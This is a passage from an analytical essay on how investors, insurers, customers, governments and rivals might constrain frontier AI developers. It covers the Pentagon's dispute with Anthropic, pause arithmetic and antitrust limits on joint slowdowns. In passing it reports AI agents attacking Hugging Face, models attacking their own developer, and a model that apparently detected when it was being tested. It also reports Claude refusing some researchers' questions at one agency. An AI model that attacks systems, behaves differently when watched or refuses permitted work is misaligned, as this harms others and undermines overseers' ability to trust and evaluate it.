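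A chip supplier can afford to invest more than other investors because part of the money comes back. Suppose Nvidia puts $30 billion into a developer, and the developer spends it all on Nvidia's chips. After paying to make the chips, Nvidia keeps about 70% of the price, or $21 billion, so its shares in the developer effectively cost $9 billion. This holds only if the developer would not have bought the chips anyway and Nvidia could not have sold them to someone else. When chips are scarce, the discount on the shares is much smaller.

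In principle, a supplier that is also an investor could apply two kinds of pressure at once. Jing worries that Nvidia will favour the developers it has invested in when it allocates scarce chips, though she knows of no public evidence that it has. She also says that Nvidia's duty to its shareholders would require such favouritism, which seems too strong given how much freedom American courts leave to directors. Nvidia also owns stakes in several competing developers, so it gains less by helping one of them win than by selling chips to all of them.

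### Lenders and insurers

A lender receives only the agreed interest however well the next model sells, but it can lose money if the developer goes bankrupt, so it should be more cautious than a shareholder.

So far, lenders' caution has been about financial risk. In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that Blue Owl, an investment firm, would not fund a $10 billion data centre in Michigan for Oracle and OpenAI, after lenders worried about Oracle's debts had pushed for stricter terms. The project, which Saline Township had tried to stop, went ahead with other funding. In the Big Sky arrangement, most of the $35 billion is debt backed by Broadcom, so the lenders have little reason to look closely at how Anthropic behaves.

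Lenders could add safety covenants to their loans. They already offer "sustainability-linked" loans, which lower the interest rate, usually by a few hundredths of a percentage point, if the borrower meets environmental targets. On $35 billion of debt, a discount of 0.05 points would save $17.5 million a year, too little to persuade a developer to delay a frontier model. A covenant that let lenders demand repayment after a serious safety failure would be a much stronger constraint, but a developer with other offers would refuse it.

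Insurers have been more openly nervous about AI. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from some policies. AIG said it had no immediate plans to use the exclusions. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the US insurance industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

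Insurers most fear that one faulty model could cause thousands of losses at once. An insurer can normally pay for one customer's losses out of the premiums of customers who had none, but not if they all use the same model and it fails everywhere on the same day.

Developers can manage without much insurance. OpenAI's cover for AI risks was reportedly worth up to $300 million in 2025, which is less than three days of its revenue at the late-2026 rate, so cancelling the policy would hardly constrain it. Insurers' exclusions for AI risks may matter more to hospitals and banks that want to use AI but can't afford to bear the risk themselves. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup, sells insurance for AI agents that have passed its audits.

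Governments could give insurers leverage over AI developers by making insurance compulsory, as the US does for nuclear power stations. Insurers would then have a financial reason to inspect developers' work, and a developer that couldn't get cover would have to stop.

### Could investors come to want restraint?

The events of 2026 mostly support the objection that investors will never hold back the growth they are paying for. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and a few months later investors valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. The Straits Times reported that concern about AI safety did not seem to have discouraged prospective investors in Anthropic. They bought its shares even though its chief executive had called for slower progress. They may not have believed him, or thought a coordinated slowdown would protect Anthropic's lead.

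Those incidents cost the developers little money, however. Investors might behave differently if courts made developers pay for the harm they cause. Liability gives investors a reason to prevent accidents that a developer could pay for, but much less reason to worry about larger ones, because shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth. Suppose releasing a model early would add $20 billion to the value of a developer worth $1 trillion, but carry a 1% chance of an accident that does $5 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $50 billion, so society would be better off waiting. But even if the developer were liable for everything, shareholders' expected loss would be about $10 billion, so they would still want the early release.

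Investors with broad portfolios have a better reason for caution, because they also own the companies that AI might damage. Saini and Wang report that Anthropic's rapid rise in early 2026 set off steep falls in software shares. If a new model added $100 billion to Anthropic's value and took $150 billion off the software industry's, a fund that owned 1% of both would lose $500 million. But many of these investors are index funds, which must hold every company in their index. They can vote their shares, but founders can outvote them at most frontier developers.

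At least one investor has stopped funding an AI developer after an accident. In October 2023 a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a company that General Motors controlled, dragged a pedestrian along a street in San Francisco. California suspended Cruise's permits and accused it of withholding information about the crash. General Motors cut its spending on Cruise in 2024 and stopped funding the taxis that December, after investing more than $10 billion. It blamed the time and cost of expanding and the growing competition, so the accident was only part of the reason. The decision was final because General Motors was Cruise's dominant owner and Cruise had no other source of money on that scale. Cruise's main competitor, Waymo, which belonged to Alphabet, kept expanding.

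## Customers, above all governments

Customers covered nearly all of Anthropic's operating costs in the third quarter of 2026, when the company had revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). A developer in that position can ignore investors for a long time, but losing its customers would affect it within weeks.

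Buyer power is a customer's ability to constrain a seller by taking its orders away. A customer has this power only if the seller can't soon replace those orders, and a fast-growing seller usually can. Anthropic's revenue grew about 47% between the second and third quarters, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*. At that rate, about 3% a week, Anthropic would have needed about four weeks to replace a tenth of its revenue. A developer whose customers are waiting because it lacks computing capacity could replace a lost order almost at once.

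OpenAI was more exposed to pressure from customers by the end of the year. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* puts its annualised revenue at $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier, and attributes much of this to the poor reception of its GPT-6.2 model. A company whose revenue has stopped growing can't easily replace a large customer, so OpenAI's customers gained some power over it that autumn.

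Fixed costs, such as Anthropic's long computing commitments, make lost orders more damaging. If Anthropic had lost 10% of its third-quarter revenue and been unable to cut any costs, its operating loss would have quadrupled to about $2.3 billion.

### Who pays OpenAI and Anthropic

Two customers, which Anthropic did not name, each provided 12% of its revenue in 2025, according to ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency*. In the first nine months of 2026, no customer provided more than 10%, though the largest five together provided about a quarter.

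Anthropic also has a broad group of business customers below those five. More than 11,900 customers spent at least $100,000 each in the year to September. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, estimates that they provided 74% of Anthropic's revenue, which works out at an average of about $2.2 million each. About 40 million smaller customers provided the rest.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft could hurt Anthropic more than any single user of Claude could, because nearly half of Anthropic's sales go through their marketplaces. That share was 11% in 2023, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. But if one of them stopped selling Claude, many of its customers could buy from Anthropic directly.

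OpenAI hasn't published comparable figures, but its revenue is probably less concentrated because much of it comes from consumers. If ChatGPT's roughly 100 million paying users each paid $20 a month, they would provide about $24 billion a year, a little under half of its total revenue, though many pay less.

The US government is a small customer for frontier AI developers. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their products to federal agencies for $1. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million over two years, and in the first quarter of 2026 the company earned about that much every four days.

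### "Any lawful use"

The Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic relaxed its usual terms for national security work but kept two bans, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Dario Amodei and gave Anthropic three days to accept that term, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the later court opinion.

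The two sides disagreed mainly about who should decide what the military does. A department spokesman said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. But he said it would not let a company dictate how it made operational decisions.

Amodei refused on 26 February. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, by Harris and Cho, quotes the company's public explanation that today's models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that mass domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. Amodei didn't think existing law was enough protection. He pointed out that the government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life.

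The department had threatened to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government compel companies to fill its orders. Amodei replied that these threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was dangerous and the other that it was essential.

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the designation and said that military contractors could not do business with the company. He signed the formal determination on 3 March, and on 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days.

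OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work within hours of Trump's order. The terms it published allowed all lawful purposes, but OpenAI said they also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. These limits depended largely on existing law and on the department's policies, which the department can change. By 1 May eight companies had agreements for classified systems. Google's agreement reportedly stated that its AI was not intended for domestic mass surveillance or for directing autonomous weapons, but gave Google no right to veto the government's lawful decisions.

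### Two laws and two courts

Anthropic sued twice on 9 March because the government had relied on two different laws. Anthropic (2026) says in its appeal brief that one designation rested on a military procurement law and the other on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The administrative law blog Notice & Comment describes the 2018 Act as rarely used and notes that the department could have wound down its relationship with Anthropic through ordinary procurement channels.

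Judge Rita Lin heard the California case, which covered the military procurement law, Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors. She suspended the measures in March and ruled against the government on 27 August. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), she wrote of the government's evidence that "the record is slim". She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it due process. According to SiliconANGLE, she noted that officials had discussed declaring Anthropic essential to national security shortly before the ban. But MeriTalk reports that her ruling left the department free to choose another supplier by lawful means.

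The other case went directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, which refused in April to suspend the designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges considered the financial risk to one company "relatively contained" compared with the danger of a court managing military technology during a war.

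On 25 September, the same court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority required only a reasonable concern about national security, not evidence that Anthropic intended harm. Claude had refused to answer some researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible military operation would break its terms. The department feared that a similar refusal during an operation could lead to deaths. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the 2018 Act required malicious intent.

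Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) finds weaknesses in the government's evidence. Anthropic had already resolved the refusals, and the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude once the department was using it. The majority found it sufficient that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

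On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to a rehearing because it has overturned rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are weak evidence for a forecast. No decision had been reported by early December.

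In December, the government could not enforce the broad ban on doing business with Anthropic unless it won its appeal against Lin's ruling. But the designation under the 2018 Act remained in force, so the department could keep Claude out of its own systems and out of what contractors built for it. A defence bill before Congress in July would bar officials from designating a domestic company a supply chain risk for declining contract terms, according to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026).

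### Customer and sovereign

The dispute doesn't fit the definition of structural leverage well. The department could withhold its orders, but these were worth at most about $2 million a week, which Anthropic hardly needed.

Hegseth's ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic threatened the company with far greater losses. If Amazon, Google and Microsoft had obeyed it literally, Anthropic would have lost most of its computing power and about $170 million a week in sales through their marketplaces. The government was pressuring Anthropic through companies that had no part in the dispute, a tactic that US law forbids unions to use.

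Some of the government's actions were ones any large customer might take, and others needed the power of a state.

| What the government did | Could a private customer do it? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Demanded new contract terms | Yes | Anthropic refused; other companies made deals |
| Stopped buying Claude | Yes | Anthropic lost a contract worth up to $200 million |
| Kept Claude out of contractors' work for the military | Yes, by writing it into their contracts | The D.C. Circuit upheld the designation |
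| Banned contractors from all business with Anthropic | No | Judge Lin ruled it unlawful |
| Threatened to use the Defense Production Act | No | It did not carry out the threat |

A private customer, such as a bank, may drop a supplier because it dislikes what the chief executive says in public. The government has less freedom to do so, because the Supreme Court held in 1996 that the First Amendment generally stops it from ending a contract in retaliation for the contractor's speech. This is why the motive mattered so much in California.

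A government's other powers can also constrain a developer more than cancelling an order would. In June, the Commerce Department reportedly imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's best models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and lifted them 18 days later. A software executive told ITPro that Anthropic could comply in time only by switching the models off for everyone.

Anthropic also had leverage over the department. It had been the first company to put frontier models on classified networks, and the department gave itself about six months to replace them. By Emerson's measure, the department probably depended on Anthropic more than Anthropic depended on it. But Anthropic never threatened to withdraw Claude from existing work, and Amodei offered to help the department switch smoothly if it chose another supplier.

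The D.C. Circuit counted that dependence against Anthropic. The majority accepted that a supplier able to refuse the military something during an operation could be a security risk, whatever its motives. If the ruling stands, any developer that keeps limits on military use could face the same designation. Seventeen former national security officials made a similar argument in October, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They also pointed out that the Pentagon still wanted access to Mythos, which is unusually good at cybersecurity.

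The government failed to make Anthropic change its terms. The company says the exclusion cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, but its revenue more than doubled in the quarter after the designation. Revenue might have grown faster without the dispute. Giving in would also have hurt the company, since some of its staff and customers had chosen it for the limits it set.

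The designation may have had more effect on other developers, although some of them would have accepted the department's terms anyway. Here a buyer used its power to remove safety limits that a developer had chosen for itself. A government could use much the same powers to demand stricter limits if it wanted developers to be more careful, but being a powerful customer does not make it want that.

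### The boycott of ChatGPT

A campaign called QuitGPT had been urging people to cancel ChatGPT since early February, mainly because OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had given $25 million to a group that supports Trump. The campaign grew much larger after OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many people cancelled their subscriptions. The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated that US users removed the ChatGPT app 295% more often on 28 February than on the day before, or almost four times as often. Few people delete an app on an ordinary day, so even that increase could represent a small share of users, and deleting the app doesn't cancel a subscription.

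QuitGPT claimed within days that more than 1.5 million people had taken part, but its count included people who had only shared posts or signed up on its website. OpenAI had about 50 million consumer subscribers at the time. Even if all 1.5 million had been subscribers who cancelled, OpenAI would have lost 3% of its subscribers and about $30 million a month.

On 2 March Sam Altman admitted that OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and announced an amendment that barred the intentional use of OpenAI's models for domestic surveillance of Americans. He also said that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement. The boycott probably helped bring about the amendment, but employees and outside critics were complaining about the same terms, and the Pentagon was willing to amend them. OpenAI kept the contract, and by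 the autumn it had more paying users than before.

Anthropic gained from the boycott. Claude reached the top of Apple's US chart of free apps that weekend, and Harris and Cho describe a surge in public use. Consumers can easily switch between chatbots, which makes a boycott easy to join and gives developers some reason to keep popular limits. But a boycott does nothing to slow AI development as a whole if people take their money to another frontier developer.

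### Buying on condition of safety

Business customers have changed how AI developers behave when the customers' own interests were at stake. In March 2023, after criticism from software developers, OpenAI stopped training its models by default on data that customers sent through its API. Samsung banned its staff from using ChatGPT that spring after some pasted in confidential code, and OpenAI soon launched a business version with stronger privacy promises.

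Large customers now routinely ask about data protection, security and reliability, but none is publicly known to have refused to buy a model until the developer showed that it had tested for catastrophic risks. A bank suffers if a model leaks its data, but it would bear only a tiny part of the damage if someone else used the model to make a weapon.

Many businesses would also find it hard to stop buying. The software company Zapier surveyed 500 US executives and found that 47% of companies would stop functioning properly if their main AI supplier shut off its service the next day, according to ITPro. Zapier sells tools that connect to many AI models, so it benefits when companies worry about depending on one supplier. But a company that depends this much on a model is badly placed to threaten to stop buying it, unless it has another model ready.

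Large customers acting together could probably win a modest concession. Anthropic's five largest customers together spent about $210 million a week in the first nine months of 2026. At its third-quarter growth rate, Anthropic would have needed about ten weeks to replace that revenue, so losing all five would have cost it up to about $2 billion. It would probably have published its safety tests to avoid that loss, but it would not have delayed a major model. If other customers were waiting for computing capacity, it might not have had to concede anything.

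Public buyers have a better reason to ask for such evidence, because they are supposed to care about harm to everyone. Their rules mostly concern other things:

- In December 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to require language models to be truthful and ideologically neutral, and to collect documents about how suppliers built and tested them.
- In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, proposed contract terms that would require AI suppliers to permit any lawful government use.
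- The same month, California's governor ordered officials to draw up certifications in which suppliers would explain their safeguards against illegal content, harmful bias and violations of civil rights.
- The European Commission has published model contract clauses on risk management and testing for high-risk AI, but public bodies don't have to use them.

The federal rules at least show that a government can require documents from suppliers before it buys, and it could also require the results of tests for dangerous capabilities. A developer would probably provide these to keep federal customers, because it has already run many of the tests and sharing the results takes little effort. Delaying a model to keep them would cost much more than most public contracts are worth.

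Procurement rules also apply only to models that a developer wants to sell to the government. The developer could still train a model that failed the government's tests, keep it off the market, and use it to speed up its own research.

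## Whether rivals undo the effect, and whether joint restraint is lawful

Suppose employees, investors or customers did make one developer stop training more capable models. Its rivals would still be training theirs. Many people conclude that constraining a single developer is pointless, including some who think AI development is moving much too fast. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. What matters is the most capable model anyone has, not which company built it.
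2. Several developers are close behind the leader.
3. If the leader stops, the others will carry on as before.
4. So a pause by the leader changes who reaches each new capability first, but hardly changes when.
5. Careful companies are easier to persuade to stop than careless ones.
6. So constraining one developer achieves little, and may leave a less careful one in front.

Anthropic made much the same argument in June 2026, warning that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up (quoted in Felstead 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, applied the argument to countries in September, saying, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" (quoted in Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*).

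The fourth premise is a claim about size, so we can check it with some arithmetic.

### How long a pause delays the frontier

If only the leader stops, and everyone else carries on at the same speed, the frontier is delayed by at most the length of the pause or the leader's lead over the next developer, whichever is shorter:

$$\text{delay} \le \min(\text{pause}, \text{lead})$$

Suppose developer B is two months behind developer A, and developer C is four months behind A. If A pauses for six months, the frontier does not advance for the first two months, while B catches up to where A stopped. B then makes each advance two months later than A would have. When A resumes, its pause has delayed the frontier by two months and left it in third place, four months behind B and two behind C.

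If several developers pause, the lead that matters is the one over the closest developer still working.

| Who pauses for six months | Delay to the frontier | Who leads afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| B | None | A, now four months ahead of C |
| A | 2 months | B, two months ahead of C |
| A and B | 4 months | C, two months ahead of A |
| A, B and C | 6 months, if nobody else is that close | A, two months ahead of B |

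A short pause is much better for the leader. If A stopped for one month, it would delay the frontier by the whole month and still be in front.

The gap between the leading American developers is probably shorter than two months. OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 each led on some benchmarks, so neither company was clearly ahead. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had been about seven months behind American ones on average since 2023. In late 2025 it put open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, about three months behind the best models of any kind. Bellamy more recently put his own open models six months behind.

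All these estimates compare models that people outside the companies can use. Axios reports that within days of releasing Astra, OpenAI revealed a stronger, unreleased model, so the true gaps could be longer or shorter than estimated.

On these figures, a pause by OpenAI or Anthropic alone would delay the frontier by a few weeks at most. If all the leading American developers stopped together, the delay might be three to seven months. Dario Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. But American developers can't gain a year by themselves if Chinese ones are seven months behind. This is presumably why he also proposes widening the gap through chip controls and a crackdown on distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the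 output of a stronger one.

Amodei wants developers to slow down rather than halt, but rivals can overtake a company that slows down just as they could during a pause. A company that works at half speed for a year loses six months of progress.

### When rivals change speed

The weakest premise in the argument is that rivals carry on as before. In the example, a fairly small change in their speed during A's six-month pause makes a large difference:

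| Speed of B and C during the pause | Effect on the frontier |
|---|---|
| Half as fast | 5 months late |
| Unchanged | 2 months late |
| 25% faster | About two weeks late |
| 50% faster | 1 month early |

If the leading developer stops, rivals might slow down too, because they learn from its research, copy its products and sometimes distil its models. They would then have to work out further advances themselves. This should matter most for developers well behind the frontier. OpenAI and Anthropic probably depend less on copying each other.

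Rivals might also speed up. If A's researchers resign in frustration and B hires them, or a cloud provider rents A's unused chips to B, the pause helps B. A's customers and investors may move to B too.

Automated research could make a pause riskier for the company that takes it. The careers advice organization 80,000 Hours points out that a one-month pause today gives competitors about a month to catch up. Once AI systems can do all of the research, a competitor might do several months' worth of work, at today's pace, in that time. A competitor working three times as fast as now would close a two-month gap in about three weeks.

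AI progress might also partly catch up with its old trend once a pause ends, according to a commenter on *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. Chips, for example, would keep improving during the pause. Powerful AI would still arrive later, but the world would have less time to adjust during the most dangerous stage.

The most hopeful possibility is that a pause leads others to act. Suppose A's six-month pause has a 10% chance of leading to a two-year pause by everyone. The expected delay would then be about 4.2 months, with more than half of it coming from the possible two-year pause. Nobody knows whether 10% is close to right. In 2023, researchers and executives signed a letter asking every developer to pause for six months, and none did.

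### Limits on use

The rule also covers only how capable the best model is. Some constraints concern what a company does with a model it already has.

Refusing a customer usually achieves little if the customer can immediately buy something similar elsewhere. The Pentagon could turn to other suppliers both when Google left Project Maven and during its dispute with Anthropic. But if only one company has a model that can do something dangerous, such as finding serious security flaws, withholding it from the public protects people for as long as the company's lead lasts. Software makers could use that time to fix the flaws.

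The first premise is wrong for accidents, because each additional developer that becomes careful makes the world safer. For example, OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face, and better controls at OpenAI could have prevented the attack regardless of what Anthropic or DeepSeek was doing.

### Irving's trial pause

Geoffrey Irving's proposal, in which one company stops first and resumes if nobody follows, is meant to deal with several of these problems. The company could stop only its largest training runs, or its smaller capability experiments as well. Irving stresses that it could define the pause by its own teams and projects, which is far easier than agreeing on a definition with competitors. It could tighten the definition later with other companies and governments. Researchers would keep their jobs and move to alignment or product work, so fewer of them should end up at a rival.

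Critics reply that a company that stops alone gives up its lead for nothing. This is a serious loss on Alexander's view, because he wants careful companies to save their lead for when AI becomes truly dangerous. Another commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum essay says that a halt by one company isn't credible without assurances and mostly helps the least responsible developers. Anthropic has said it would expect to pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably paused too.

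A company with a two-month lead would lose fairly little from a one-month trial. But a month is probably too short for a competitor's board to respond, let alone a legislature, and a company that is level with its rival would lose first place immediately. The effect would also depend on who was behind. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a two-player race model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one of its four outcomes, both sides would rather pause but fear being cheated, so a trial could build trust. In another, the leader pauses while the laggard sprints.

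Actual pauses have been short and partial. In August 2026 OpenAI suspended some of Astra's training for about two weeks to tighten its security, and held back its largest planned run for longer. Anthropic also paused some work that summer, but in response to attacks by its own models, so the two cases don't show that one company's pause leads to another's. OpenAI's pause also didn't settle whether Astra was safe. OpenAI released the model even though, according to 80,000 Hours, it detected about half the time that it was being tested, and the testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether it was safe.

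Developers' own safety rules also depend on what rivals do. In 2023 Anthropic promised to halt work that might be dangerous. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock* (2026) reports that the company loosened this promise in early 2026 and would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor. OpenAI said in 2025 that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without similar protections. Anthropic's position is reasonable for one company, since a pause without a lead hardly slows frontier development. But if every company adopted it, at most one would ever have to pause, and none would if the race were close.

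### Which inputs bind every developer

Employees and investors usually constrain one company at a time, so that company's lead over its rivals limits what they can achieve. Refusing to invest can even help a rival, because an investor who turns down OpenAI may well fund Anthropic instead. To achieve more, employees would have to organise at several developers, as the conditional pledge tries to do, and investors would have to agree among themselves.

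Cutting off chips can avoid this problem if it affects every developer. Nvidia would only help OpenAI's rivals by refusing to sell to OpenAI, but if TSMC stopped making advanced AI chips, developers everywhere would soon run short, including Google, which designs its own. In the example, A, B and C would all slow down together, and the gaps between them would hardly matter. The "hardwired pause" relies on slowing all developers at once. Cloud providers have a narrower reach, since Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle could together constrain most American developers but not DeepSeek.

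The suppliers best able to slow all frontier developers have the least desire to do so, and the employees who most want a slowdown can mostly slow only their own employer.

### Why competitors can't simply agree to slow down

If one company's pause is nearly useless and a joint one might work, the obvious step is for the companies to agree to pause together. But that could violate the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, which prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh the harm such an agreement does to competition against its benefits, a test called the rule of reason. However, they condemn a few kinds of agreement automatically, or "per se", without considering the justification. One kind is an agreement between competitors to limit output, and a joint pause could fall into this category because the companies would be agreeing to stop making new products.

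The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. Felstead discusses a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under it, a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers pause work on similar models until someone fixes the problem.

| Version of the scheme | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself whether to pause | Low, because there is no agreement |
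| Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who can trigger pauses | Moderate, because one company's failed test stops another's product |
| The companies sign a pausing agreement with each other | High, because a court may condemn it per se |

Felstead notes that the commitments, checks and penalties for cheating that would make a pause work are also the best evidence that competitors made an illegal agreement.

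A safety defence might fail even under the rule of reason. In 1978 a professional society for engineers argued before the Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding because competing on price would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court rejected this defence because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. A judge might be more sympathetic to companies worried about a global catastrophe, but those companies would risk years of litigation and damages of three times the losses they caused.

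The suspicion is reasonable. Most of Anthropic's computing bill goes on training, research and its own use of Claude. If all the developers agreed to do less research, each could save billions of dollars without losing customers to the others. They would want this deal even if they thought AI was perfectly safe. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, argues that joint pacing would benefit established companies like Anthropic at the expense of newer ones.

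### The waiver and the White House accord

In his September essay, Amodei asked the US government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. The waiver is arguably not narrow, since *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) describes it as permission for competitors to discuss joint limits on the pace of development, which is close to the centre of what antitrust law forbids. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request a ruse. Sam Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption to start work on safety.

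On 29 September, President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using his preferred name for AI. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, as did OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder met Trump but did not sign.

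The voluntary one-page accord asks each company to monitor its models with internal controls, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an outside auditor, and give the results to a committee of independent directors. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* finds that this hardly goes beyond what the companies had already promised. It suggests that their agreement to meet regularly to set safety standards could matter more. This may be the most important part of the accord if it works as the waiver Amodei wanted.

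The accord probably works only partly as an antitrust waiver. Federal officials would find it awkward to prosecute companies for meetings the president asked for. But the president can't repeal the Sherman Act by signing an accord, and state attorneys general and private customers can still sue. The accord also makes each company responsible for the safety of its own technology, which gives little support to a joint limit on the speed of development.

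The government has a stronger tool in the Defense Production Act, which the Pentagon threatened to use against Anthropic. One provision lets officials sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors and gives those companies a defence against antitrust claims. The government used this provision to coordinate medical supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic. Nothing suggests it has used it for AI.

Felstead points out that a law requiring every developer to stop at a certain level of danger would avoid the problem, because companies that obey a law aren't conspiring. Amodei moved in this direction in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposed principles for legislation alongside Anthropic's voluntary steps.

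### The lawsuit over a joint slowdown

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay, four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (as xAI is now also called) and Google in federal court in California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the US. They say that the companies agreed to slow down when Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly endorsed Amodei's essay on the day it appeared, and that subscribers will get worse products as a result.

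*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs object to the companies deciding together to slow down, but not to each company deciding to do so by itself. As earlier evidence, they cite "Pacing the Frontier", the July letter by AI company employees, which mentions the pressure on each company not to slow down unilaterally.

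The plaintiffs' evidence of an agreement looks thin. Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly said they liked a proposal, but none is known to have promised a particular limit. The Supreme Court held in 2007 that competitors who behave alike haven't necessarily conspired. The July letter is even weaker evidence, because it asked the US government for help, and companies may lobby the government together without breaking antitrust law. The plaintiffs will also have to show that the slowdown harmed them, and OpenAI released another model, GPT-6.2, that autumn. But if the companies set a joint limit at the meetings promised in the accord, a similar lawsuit would be much stronger.

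The case is still at an early stage. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the other defendants and take its part to private arbitration. *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported on 16 November that the judge had refused to let it separate. By early December, nobody had reported a ruling on whether the companies made an illegal agreement.

Developers now also face a lawsuit for the opposite reason. In November four nonprofits asked a California state court to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI from developing or releasing new models, saying the companies are endangering public health, according to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*. Such an order would be extraordinary, but it would bind all five companies at once without needing their agreement.

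### Unions at two companies

Scott Alexander suggests that employees of rival companies could make deals that their employers can't. Suppose OpenAI's managers want to build a model with reasoning that researchers can't read, and say that Anthropic will do it first if they don't. An employee union at OpenAI could ask a union at Anthropic whether its members would strike to stop Anthropic from building one. If they would, both unions could refuse to work on such a model, and neither company would have to fear losing to the other. Alexander admits that Meta or DeepSeek could still build the model, but he hopes the deal would become an industry standard or a starting point for governments.

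US antitrust law treats workers more generously than companies. The Clayton Act of 1914 declares that human labour is not a commodity, and together with a later law it exempts much of what unions do. In *Hutcheson* (1941), the Supreme Court said the exemption applies as long as a union acts in its own interest and doesn't combine with non-labour groups.

A union that combined with employers lost its antitrust exemption in *Allen Bradley* (1945). The union, which represented electricians in New York City, had persuaded local contractors to buy equipment only from local manufacturers that employed its members. The manufacturers agreed to sell in the city only to contractors that also employed the union's members. Outside manufacturers couldn't sell there, and prices rose. The Court held that the union could have sought the same things on its own, but couldn't help businesses create a monopoly.

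A 1965 case, *Pennington*, is even closer to Alexander's example. The Court said that a union may seek the same wages from every employer, but loses its exemption if it agrees with one group of employers to impose those wages on others. By the same reasoning, OpenAI's union could decide for itself to support a strike at Anthropic, but it would lose its exemption if Altman accepted its demand on condition that the union made Anthropic accept it too.

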